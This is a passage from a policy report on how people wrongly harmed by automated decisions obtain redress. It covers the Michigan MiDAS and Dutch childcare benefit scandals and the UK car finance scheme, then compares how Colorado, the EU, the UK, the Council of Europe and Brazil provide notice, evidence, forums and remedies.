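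An initial state review found that 93% of the cases it checked were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). The union settled its case in February 2017, and the settlement required the agency to stop seizing wages and tax refunds from people accused in the relevant period. One of the lawyers expected more than 35,000 reversals (InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*).

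The agency also reopened the cases of people who had never appealed. The numbers of reversals in the table are based on the results in the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never appealed, decided by software alone | 40,195 | About 34,200 | 85% |
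| Never appealed, flagged by software and sent to an investigator | 22,589 | About 9,900 | 44% |
| Resolved through an appeal | 4,955 | Not published | Not published |

Michigan's agency also rechecked the decisions of the majority who hadn't appealed, so it is possible to estimate roughly what share of wrong decisions appeals had reached, which appeal records alone almost never show. If all 4,955 appeals had succeeded, they would have corrected about 10% of the wrong findings, and the review corrected the other 90%. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed the agency's decision in 41% of its cases of all kinds. At that rate, appeals would have corrected about 4% of the wrong findings. Both estimates assume that the agency's review was accurate. Sending a case to an investigator also seems to have helped (middle row), though nearly half of those findings still turned out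 to be wrong.

The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They might still have had to repay the benefits, but not pay the penalty. The refunds came to $20.8 million, or about $470 per reversed case. People accused in October 2013 had waited nearly four years for the review to finish.

Kohl reports that the agency kept treating some unappealed findings as final and taking people's wages and tax refunds to collect on them. This is hard to reconcile with a review of every case, unless those findings fell outside the review period or the review upheld them. Either way, reopening cases under one settlement did not end every dispute about the system.

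The refunds also did not compensate people for lost homes, bankruptcies or damaged credit records. A separate class action sought compensation for these losses, but for far fewer people. State law gave people only six months after a seizure to start a claim, and a 2019 ruling by the state's Supreme Court cut the number eligible, according to State of Michigan (2022). The AI Incident Database records that the settlement covered only people whose money or property the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015.

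The court gave final approval to the $20 million settlement on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The settlement covered 3,206 people, about 8% of the roughly 40,000 the system had wrongly accused. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports an average award of $1,923 for financial losses, another $1,139 for each member, and hardship payments averaging $4,131 for 969 of them. The state planned to pay them in early 2024. Most of the wrongly accused people outside the settlement appear to have received no more than a refund by 2026, and the lawsuit did not cover many of them because the state had taken their money too early.

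### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit to parents in advance and checks their claims later. For years it demanded a full year's benefit back over small errors, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning risk model to choose which applications to check, which treated not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of risk. But the worst of the harm came from officials and from strict rules that the courts upheld.

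A group of parents in Eindhoven lost their benefits in 2014. They and their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, did much to uncover the scandal. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, advised in March 2017 that these parents be compensated, but her superiors did not act. The National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion about 232 families that August. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, did not abandon the rule of full repayment until October 2019. In December 2020 the government promised every victim at least €30,000, and resigned the following month.

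The state had the records of everyone whose benefit it had stopped or reclaimed, but it asked parents to apply and examined each application. The finance ministry's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026) reports that 69,577 parents had applied by the end of 2025 and that the authorities had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. The average award was about €40,400. By then, the state had paid more than €1.7 billion in total, according to an answer to the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

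| End of year | Applications | Full assessments completed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 49,491 | 5,333 |
| 2022 | 59,417 | 20,435 |
| 2023 | 68,376 | 34,911 |
| 2024 | 69,251 | About 57,500 |
| 2025 | 69,577 | 69,218 |

The figures for completed assessments include about 9,000 people who withdrew from the full assessment, some after receiving €30,000. Others got that sum after a quicker first check, so the table overstates how long some people waited for any money.

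A full assessment took time because a caseworker reconstructed what had happened in each year and listened to the parent's account. It also identified about 14,740 parents, a third of all recognised victims, who had failed the quick first check. A faster scheme that relied on the records alone would have left many of them out, unless it had used looser criteria.

Some parents are still waiting for payment of losses above the standard award, such as a lost home or business. The minister responsible is now Palmen, who had urged compensation in 2017. In *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), a letter to parliament, she reported more than 20,000 applications for extra losses by June 2026 and expected about 26,000. The committee that used to assess them would have needed another ten to twenty years. The government has moved parents to quicker routes based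 largely on standard amounts, and aims to finish by the end of 2027. One of these routes had produced signed agreements with about 75 parents after six months. In June 2026 the Council of State found that fines for late decisions no longer made the government decide faster.

In some cases the authority lacked the records to show that it had written to parents before stopping their benefit, and this could count in the parents' favour. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. Palmen rejects that conclusion. She says the surviving mailing records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent replied. Settling the question would require assessing every parent again, which she has refused to do. The authority might have avoided the dispute by keeping complete files from the beginning.

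### Repayment ordered by a regulator

In these three cases the state had to correct its own mistakes. When private firms cause the harm, a regulator can sometimes make a whole industry pay. The largest current British example involves car loans, not AI. Dealers who arranged the loans often earned commission from the lender without clearly telling the customer. Under some agreements, the dealer could earn more by raising the interest rate.

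The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) banned that practice in January 2021, but did not order repayment for older loans. Borrowers then pursued their own cases. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court upheld the claim of Marcus Johnson, whose lender had paid the dealer a commission of £1,651, and rejected most of two other borrowers' arguments. A British law lets the FCA require firms to set up a redress scheme if a failure is widespread, has caused losses that a court would compensate, and is best dealt with through such a scheme. The FCA published the final rules for a car loan scheme in March 2026.

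The FCA's *Millions of car finance customers to get payouts this year* (2026) describes a scheme covering 12.1 million loan agreements made between 2007 and 2024, with an average payment of about £830. Lenders must search their records and write to customers who have not complained but are probably owed money. For most people, the payment is the average of the commission and an estimated loss. The lender estimates the loss by cutting the interest rate by 17% or 21%, depending on the date of the loan, so borrowers do not have to prove what rate they would have got from an honest dealer. In the claim over Google's tracking of iPhone users, English judges refused to allow a standard estimate of this kind in place of individual proof.

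Even this scheme is not fully automatic, because customers who have not complained must opt in. The FCA expects 75% of eligible people to do so, down from the 85% it assumed a few months earlier, according to its *Motor finance redress scheme* (FCA, 2026). At 75%, lenders would pay £7.5 billion and keep about £2.5 billion that they would owe if everyone took part. The forecast is still nearly three times the Robodebt registration rate.

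The FCA estimates that lenders would spend £1.6 billion on administering the scheme, compared with about £8 billion on handling the same disputes one by one through complaints, the ombudsman and the courts. It values the time consumers would spend at £77 million with the scheme and £251 million without it.

But nobody has received money under the scheme yet. Three lenders and a consumer group, Consumer Voice, challenged it. On 2 July 2026 the Upper Tribunal suspended parts of it, so lenders do not have to calculate or pay compensation until the legal process ends. The hearing will run from 16 February to 3 March 2027 (Wraight, 2026, *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended*). If the tribunal upholds the scheme and nobody appeals, the FCA expects payments to begin in 2027. If the tribunal strikes it down, people will have to complain individually,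 and the Financial Ombudsman Service is already preparing for a large rise in cases.

The regulator also made an error of its own, putting a group of loans in the wrong category in the data behind the interest-rate adjustment, according to Business Quarter's *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors* (2026). It found the error before any money went out, while it was preparing its response to the legal challenges. On 26 November it added a statement about the compensation calculation to the scheme's page, *PS26/3* (FCA, 2026). A standard formula can underpay or overpay millions of people at once, much as a faulty scoring model can. A scheme that pays by formula should therefore let outsiders check the formula and data before the first payment.

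### Complaints compared with automatic correction

An invented example shows how much difference correction without complaints could make. Suppose an AI system wrongly refuses 10,000 people. Half of them learn of the refusal, 5% of those complain, and 34% of the complaints succeed. The success rate comes from appeals to American marketplace insurers and the other two rates are assumptions. The number of people who get a remedy is

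10,000 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.34 = 85

If someone establishes the error and the organisation then corrects 90% of the decisions, 9,000 people get a remedy. Let *e* be the chance that anyone establishes the error. On average, automatic correction helps as many people as complaints do when

*e* × 9,000 = 85, so *e* = 0.94%

The required chance rises if the complaint route improves.

| Complaint route | People with a remedy | Chance of proof at which automatic correction does as well |
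|---|---|---|
| Half learn, 5% complain, 34% succeed | 85 | 0.94% |
| Everyone learns, 5% complain, 34% succeed | 170 | 1.9% |
| Everyone learns, 11.5% complain, 80.7% succeed | 928 | 10.3% |

The last row uses the rates for prior authorisation in Medicare Advantage, which are among the best in American health insurance. Automatic correction still needs only about a one-in-ten chance of proof to match them. Its advantage shrinks if people have to register. If only 28% register, as in the second Robodebt settlement, correction reaches 2,800 people, and the chance needed to match the first row rises to 3%.

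These averages leave out a large difference in risk. With a 0.94% chance of proof, automatic correction would help nobody in 99 cases out of 100, while the complaint route would help about 85 people each time. A government that closed its appeal route because it expected to correct mistakes centrally would be taking that risk on behalf of people who could lose their income.

Closing the appeal route would also make proof less likely. In the first row, 250 people complain. Suppose each complaint has a one-in-1,000 chance of leading someone to the fault in the system, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

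1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

and the expected number of people helped by automatic correction is about 2,000. The complaints would then do far more good by exposing the fault than by winning their own cases. Real complaints about one system are not independent, since a reviewer who misses the fault once may keep missing it. The calculation still shows why a low number of successful complaints is a poor reason to abolish a complaint route.

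### When nobody establishes the error

Every repayment described here depended on people who fought their own cases first. The tribunal appeals and Amato's lawsuit came before the Robodebt refunds, the accused and their lawyers exposed MiDAS, parents in Eindhoven drew attention to the Dutch scandal, and Johnson's case shaped the car loan scheme. If nobody can detect a fault, automatic correction helps none of its victims. A hiring model that slightly underrates older applicants might never produce an injustice as obvious as a demand for A$14,000 from someone who owed nothing.

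An organisation can also keep one person's win from helping others, as the Australian government did when it accepted its losses at the tribunal and cancelled the debts of people who sued. A law could prevent this by requiring an organisation, when a tribunal rejects the method behind a decision, to either appeal within a fixed time or apply the ruling to everyone whose case used the same method. If this rule had existed in 2017, Australia would have had to defend averaging in public or stop using it more than two years earlier. The tribunal would also have to publish the ruling so that advisers could check whether the organisation obeyed.

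An auditor could recheck a random sample of uncontested refusals each year without waiting for a lawsuit, and a high error rate would trigger a review of the rest. This would find mistakes that no affected person could recognise, but the auditor would need access to the data and the independence to report bad news. Independence matters because officials in Australia and the Netherlands kept collecting the money after receiving legal warnings.

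Even a complete correction may come too late to restore what people lost. A refund works best when the person lost money and can manage without it for a while. A flat that went to another tenant in 2021 is no longer available, and Robodebt's refunds could not help the people who had taken their own lives. Urgent decisions therefore still need a quick individual review, with automatic correction afterwards for everyone who did not ask for one.

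## Test current and proposed AI laws step by step

A law can give people a right to challenge an AI decision and still omit something they need in order to use it. Putting the same seven questions to each law is a quick way to find the gaps:

1. Notice: must the deployer tell people that AI played a part in an adverse decision, even if they don't ask?
2. Evidence: can they get the data and reasons they need to check the decision?
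3. Cost: can they enforce the law without risking money they can't afford to lose?
4. Help: does anyone have to give them free advice or representation?
5. Forum: can they take their own case to an independent body that must decide it and can bind the deployer?
6. Collective route: can one case cover many people?
7. Remedy without a claim: can people who never complained get a correction or a payment?

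The answers in the table take into account existing courts, regulators and legal services that a person could use to enforce the law in question. They leave out other laws the person might rely on instead, such as discrimination law.

| | Colorado's SB 26-189 | EU AI Act | UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Council of Europe AI convention | Brazil's data protection law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Yes | From December 2027, for listed uses | Only for fully automated decisions | Partly | No |
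| Evidence | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
| Cost | Partly | Partly | Partly | No rule | Yes, for small claims |
| Help | No | No | No | No rule | Partly |
| Forum | No | Partly | Yes, a court | Partly | Yes |
| Collective route | No | Yes, for consumers | Opt-in only | No rule | Yes |
| Remedy without a claim | Partly | No | No | No rule | No |

### Colorado's SB 26-189

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, became law in May 2026 and applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It covers education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, with large exceptions. Many insurers and most health plans only have to follow other rules. Content moderation and fraud prevention are exempt, and the fraud exemption might exclude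 a system like Michigan's MiDAS. The job rules protect employees and people applying to become employees, so a delivery rider who works as a contractor may not be protected.

The law applies when an AI system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the result, so a deployer can't avoid it by adding a nominal reviewer, as some have tried under the GDPR. California's new rules start on the same day and are narrower. They apply only where a business decides without real human involvement, and they exclude most small businesses (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). But covered businesses must usually offer either an opt-out from the automated decision or an appeal to a person who can overturn it.

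Colorado gets a "yes" for notice because the deployer must write to the person within 30 days of an adverse decision. The notice must describe the decision and the part AI played, and explain how to get the system's name, its developer and the sources of the data. The notice required before use is much weaker, since a link on a website is enough. The attorney general is writing detailed rules. An August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), gives the example of an employer that picks 10 of 87 applicants for interview and has to notify the other 77. Such a rule would help the applicant in 400th place, who otherwise hears nothing.

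Deployers still judge for themselves whether their system influenced a decision, which is how so many New York employers came to publish nothing. A later draft, from October, presumes that an output about a person influenced the decision if the decision-maker looked at it and the decision agreed with it, unless the deployer shows otherwise. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, that this confuses correlation with causation. A careful reviewer who reaches the same answer independently would indeed trigger the presumption, but the deployer can rebut it with a record of the independent review, which nobody else has.

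Some of the evidence rules are good. Deployers must keep records for three years, and the August draft would require them to disclose the main reasons for a decision, the person's score and the name of every data source. If a landlord got an eviction record from a data broker and has no documents to support it, the applicant's word that it is wrong would be enough. Crenshaw wants deployers to name only categories of sources and to keep scores private, because applicants could use them to work out how a model operates. But a renter who learns only that the landlord used "public records" doesn't know which database to correct. The table's answer is "partly" because deployers can withhold trade secrets, and people can correct facts but not the scores or predictions based on them.

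A person can also ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, must look at the available evidence and must not simply default to the system's output. The August draft adds that the deployer must record when each review started and finished, which would expose reviews that last a second or two. But the draft also weakens the right with an example in which a shop's system refuses a customer a store card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked and that her credit score was below the threshold, and the draft treats that as a complete review. By that standard, Mary Louis's landlord could have completed a review by confirming that the software worked and that her score of 324 was below the minimum of 443.

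The main weakness is enforcement. The law creates no private right of action, so only the attorney general can act when a deployer sends no notice or refuses a review. Before acting, he must give the deployer 60 days to fix the breach, unless it was knowing or repeated or he thinks it can't be fixed. The 60-day rule expires in 2030. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of an extra post. That is roughly 800 hours, enough for about 80 complaints a year statewide if each took ten hours. According to Crenshaw, the department has also said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

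This explains most of the remaining answers in the Colorado column. Asking for a review or complaining to the attorney general is free, but a person whom the deployer ignores cannot enforce the law. The law doesn't fund advisers or allow class actions over a missing notice or review. If the attorney general sues, Colorado's consumer protection law lets a court order payments to people who were harmed, including those who never complained, but deployers don't have to look for these people on their own initiative.

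People can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the new law helps them do so. It confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable, divides responsibility according to fault, and voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. But each normally pays only its own share, so if a court found a bankrupt developer 70% responsible, the claimant might collect only 30% of her award.

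### Rules and a lawsuit still pending in Colorado

The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027. His department took comments until a hearing on 26 October (Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). At the hearing, technology and banking groups complained about the short timetable and conflicts with existing law (Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). EPIC, a privacy group, objected that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. The deadlines and presumptions in the drafts could still change.

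Elon Musk's company xAI added to the uncertainty in April 2026 by suing over the 2024 law, arguing among other things that it compelled speech, burdened trade between states and was too vague (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The federal government sided with xAI. On 27 April the court suspended enforcement of that law at both parties' request (Gibson 2026, *xAI v. Weiser*).

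The new law drops many of the provisions that xAI challenged, so some or all of its claims may be moot, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. But xAI could still seek an injunction. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* quotes terms that give it 28 days to do so after the state adopts final rules for the 2024 law or any replacement. If the state adopts the rules on the last permitted day, xAI could file as late as 29 January 2027. StateScoop reported that the attorney general had told the court he did not intend to enforce any replacement law until the rulemaking was finished.

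### The EU AI Act

The AI Act mostly regulates how companies build and sell AI systems, but it gives individuals two rights. Anyone who believes someone has broken the act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the type of regulator that checks product safety. A person can also ask a deployer that relied on a high-risk system for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of a decision that seriously affects her. High-risk uses include hiring and dismissal, public benefits, credit scoring, and life and health insurance. Tenant screening is not on the list, although a landlord's tool that amounts to a credit score might qualify.

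The right to an explanation is wider than the GDPR's in that it applies even when a person made the final decision. It covers the role of the system and the main elements of the decision, but it does not entitle anyone to the underlying data or set a deadline for the reply. Deployers will have to keep the system's logs for at least six months, but most lawsuits last much longer than that. Equality bodies and similar authorities can demand technical documents that an individual can't get. Together these provisions justify a "partly" for evidence.

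The authority has to take complaints into account when it plans its work, but it doesn't have to decide any particular one and cannot award compensation. This makes the right weaker than the right to complain to a data protection authority, which lets the person go to court if the authority does nothing. Complaining is free, but the act has no special rule to protect someone who sues and doesn't fund advisers. The act's strongest point is its link to representative actions by consumer organisations. An authority can also make a developer fix or withdraw a faulty system, which protects future applicants but doesn't reopen earlier refusals.

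Most of this will not apply for some time. In 2026 the EU amended the act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The rules for high-risk systems on the act's list of uses, including the deployer's duty to tell people about those systems, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. The articles on complaints and explanations still start in August 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system were delayed, so a deployer could argue that nobody has a right to an explanation until December 2027.

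The delay is longer for older systems. The act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules started, unless someone significantly changes their design. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A job applicant rejected in 2029 may therefore need to find out when the developer first sold the hiring tool and how much its design has changed since.

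### The UK's 2025 act and the call for an AI bill

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the limits the UK had inherited from the GDPR on serious decisions made by machine alone. Since February 2026, organisations can make such decisions in most situations, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, ask for human intervention and contest it.

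Those safeguards apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement". A claimant usually can't see whether an official considered her case or just clicked "accept", so the organisation initially decides whether the safeguards apply. Ministers can define meaningful involvement more precisely through regulations. Setting minimum standards for the reviewer's time, information and authority would help claimants more than adding safeguards that don't apply to them.

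Since June 2026 organisations have also had to run a data protection complaints process and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. They must then respond without undue delay, but the act sets no final deadline. Complaining to the regulator is also free, though it may not lead to a decision that helps the person. A court can order the organisation to comply and pay compensation, so the table has a "yes" for forum. In anything bigger than a small claim, the loser normally pays the winner's legal costs. A charity can bring a data claim for people who authorise it to, but in 2021 the government decided not to allow such claims for people who haven't.

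The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) finds these protections inadequate. The committee, drawn from both houses of Parliament, held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. It concludes that people are often unaware that AI affects them and that no single body coordinates the regulators, which leaves some people without redress. It also finds that large developers are too free to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to prevent the harm. Colorado's ban on some contract terms that shift liability is one possible answer, though it covers only discrimination.

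The committee wants an AI bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions. It cannot make law itself, and the government had two months from 14 September 2026 to reply. Whether the new regulator would improve access to redress depends on the powers the bill gives it. Several of the "partly" and "no" answers in the UK column would change if the regulator could decide individual complaints or order a deployer to recheck everyone's case, but they would stay roughly the same if it could only coordinate other regulators and fine companies.

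### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The UK, the EU and the United States were among the first to sign. Article 14 requires states to provide "accessible and effective remedies" when AI violates human rights. People should be able to complain to a competent authority and get enough information to contest a decision and, where appropriate, the use of the system. Article 15 requires procedural safeguards when an AI system significantly affects someone's rights.

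The second part of that duty on information is unusual. It would support someone who argues that a benefits agency should not use a scoring model at all, a complaint that internal reviewers rarely accept. But the treaty binds only states that ratify it, and it leaves them wide discretion. They need to inform affected people only "where appropriate", and can choose how to deal with private companies. The treaty has no rules on lawyers' fees, legal aid or collective cases. A rejected applicant can't sue under it, so its practical value depends on national laws like the others in the table.

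### Brazil's older procedures

Brazil's general data protection law, in force since 2020, says little about AI, but Brazilians can enforce it fairly cheaply. People can ask for a review of a decision that a machine made alone, including one about their credit or employment profile, and for clear information on the criteria used. If the company withholds this information, citing trade secrets, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. A judge can also shift the burden of proof to the company when the claim is plausible and the person would struggle to prove it.

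Under the law, a company does not have to mention the automated decision when it refuses someone, and the review need not involve a person. The original 2018 text required a human reviewer, but the government had removed that requirement by 2019.

Brazil does better than the others on cost and forum because of its small claims courts, which date from 1995. They charge nothing at first instance, and a claimant who loses there doesn't normally pay the other side's costs. For claims up to 20 times the monthly minimum wage, or about R$32,000 in 2026, neither side needs a lawyer. Appeals require a lawyer and cost money. Public defenders can bring collective cases as well as represent people who can't afford a lawyer, but many towns have no public defender. If a collective case over a shared loss succeeds, everyone affected can rely on the result, but they still have to come forward to prove what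 they lost. If the case fails, people who stayed out of it can still sue by themselves.

None of these procedures was designed for AI. A country that already has public defenders and courts that are cheap to use could gain more from adding a notice requirement like Colorado's than from setting up a new AI tribunal.

### A rejected tenant in Denver

Suppose a landlord in Denver turns down an applicant on 1 February 2027 because of a screening score. The landlord has until 3 March to send her the notice. If she receives it that day and immediately asks for her data and a human review, the August draft gives the landlord another 45 days, until 17 April. She might not learn that the refusal was a mistake until then, more than ten weeks after she lost the flat.

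The draft requires the landlord to suspend an adverse decision during the review "where possible". This works well for a tenant whose lease is about to end, because she can stay in her home. For a new applicant, the landlord would have to keep a flat empty, and will probably say that this isn't possible. The draft also presumes that a review is commercially reasonable when the harm is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need. Its housing examples concern existing tenants who lose their homes, so an applicant who can rent elsewhere might not benefit from this presumption.

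If the landlord ignores her request, she can complain to the attorney general. Once the review deadline has passed on 17 April, the attorney general could send the landlord a notice of violation, and the landlord would have 60 days, until mid-June, to cure it. Older laws give her better options. If the score relied on another person's eviction record, federal credit reporting law lets her dispute it with the screening company and sue if the company handles the dispute badly. If she suspects discrimination, she can file a free complaint with the state's civil rights agency. The new law's notice to her would still be useful, because it would include the score, the developer and perhaps the source of the wrong record.

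### A benefit claimant in Leeds

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The department says staff make the decisions. An internal assessment released in 2024 found that the model flagged people at different rates depending on their age, disability and nationality. Suppose a similar model flags a woman in Leeds who already receives the benefit, and an official suspends her payments while checking her documents.

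Nobody has to mention the model in her letter. The new safeguards for automated decisions probably don't apply, because the department will say that the official was meaningfully involved. She can't appeal to the tribunal against a suspension. She can send the documents quickly, complain, or ask for judicial review, in which a court decides whether an authority acted lawfully. Legal aid can cover judicial review if her income is low enough and her case strong enough, but she would have to find a lawyer while she had no money coming in.

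Her position improves if the department then ends her benefit. She can ask for a reconsideration within a month and, after that, appeal to the free tribunal. The tribunal will decide whether she qualifies for the benefit, so she doesn't have to show that the model was wrong or even know that it exists. That makes an ordinary benefits appeal much more useful to her than any of the rights in the 2025 act. But it won't help the next person the model flags, because the judge may never hear about the model and the ruling won't bind other tribunals. If the department had to tell the tribunal when an algorithm had flagged a claim, judges could notice a pattern.

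### A dismissed delivery rider in Milan

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, applies when a delivery company closes a rider's account. A human must make any decision to close the account. The company must give written reasons no later than the day the closure takes effect and provide a contact person who can discuss it. The rider can ask for a review and must get a proper written answer within two weeks. If the closure infringed the rider's rights, the company must reverse it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. These rules protect self-employed riders as well as employees.

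This is much closer to what he needs than anything in the AI Act. The deadlines are short enough to help someone living on weekly earnings, courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and a union can help him. But a directive normally binds a private company only through national law, so if Italy's rules are late or incomplete, he cannot simply rely on the directive's text against the company.

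He could still rely on the GDPR and Italian employment law, which have worked for riders before. In 2020 a court in Palermo treated a rider whom Glovo had cut off from its app as an employee, and ordered the company to take him back. Weeks later a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's ranking system was discriminatory, because it lowered riders' rankings for missed shifts without considering whether they had been ill or on strike. Trade unions brought that case, so no rider had to sue in his own name.

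The main danger for the Milan rider is missing a deadline. An Italian employee generally has 60 days to object to a dismissal in writing and another 180 days to start a case. A rider who assumes that he is self-employed and has no rights could miss the first deadline before learning otherwise. Workers on low incomes pay no court fee, and the poorest qualify for legal aid, but the loser may have to pay the other side's costs.

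### The case for fewer private lawsuits

Colorado left enforcement to its attorney general partly because businesses fear what private lawsuits would cost. Their best example is Illinois, where a 2008 law lets people sue companies that collect fingerprints or face scans without consent, for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. In 2023 the state's highest court held that each scan could count as a separate violation. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers who had scanned their fingers at work. White Castle settled for around $9 million. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one award.

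That episode is a strong argument against damages that multiply without limit, but a weaker one against letting people sue at all, as a comparison with Texas suggests. Texas also has a law on biometric data, but only its attorney general can enforce it. He brought the first case in 2022, against Facebook's owner, Meta, 13 years after the law took its present form. Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024, and the money went to the state rather than to the people affected. In Illinois, Facebook users had already won a $650 million settlement over similar technology, and about 1.6 million of them received around $400 each. Two cases aren't enough to tell which system deters companies better.

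A second objection is uncertainty. Crenshaw points out that Colorado has not defined "egregious and intentional violations" or published an estimate of compliance costs, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. Businesses that must comply the day after the rules appear have a fair complaint. A later start date for lawsuits, or protection for deployers that follow the official examples, would address it. Leaving all enforcement to the attorney general may also keep the law uncertain for longer. A landlord could learn from court rulings which reviews were good enough, but not from the annual totals of cases brought and chances to cure offered that the attorney general must report from 2028.

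Private lawsuits can also attract weak claims, especially if suing is free. Brazil had about 250,000 lawsuits over credit scoring by 2014, when one of its highest courts ruled on the issue in a test case. It held that scoring was lawful and that people could not win damages merely for having a score, but could if a lender refused them because of wrong or outdated data. The ruling resolved a huge number of weak claims at once and let the strong ones continue. Fees are a less precise way to screen claims, since the British tribunal fees deterred about two-thirds of claimants without raising the share who won.

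Supporters of private lawsuits also face a problem, because a right to sue helps few people who lack a lawyer. In Colorado, a narrower right might work better than full damages claims. A person who received no notice, data or review could ask a small claims judge to order the deployer to provide it and to award a fixed sum, such as $500. The deployer could avoid paying by providing the missing notice, data or review within 14 days. Deployers would still have a chance to cure violations, but the cure would have to benefit the person who complained.

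The cost to an honest business would be small. A landlord that refused 1,000 applicants a year, forgot to send the notice to 2% of them and ignored a quarter of the resulting requests would owe at most $2,500. A landlord that never sent notices and ignored every request would risk $500,000. Under the present law, that second landlord could wait for the attorney general's letter and start complying within 60 days, unless the attorney general could show that it had broken the law knowingly or repeatedly.
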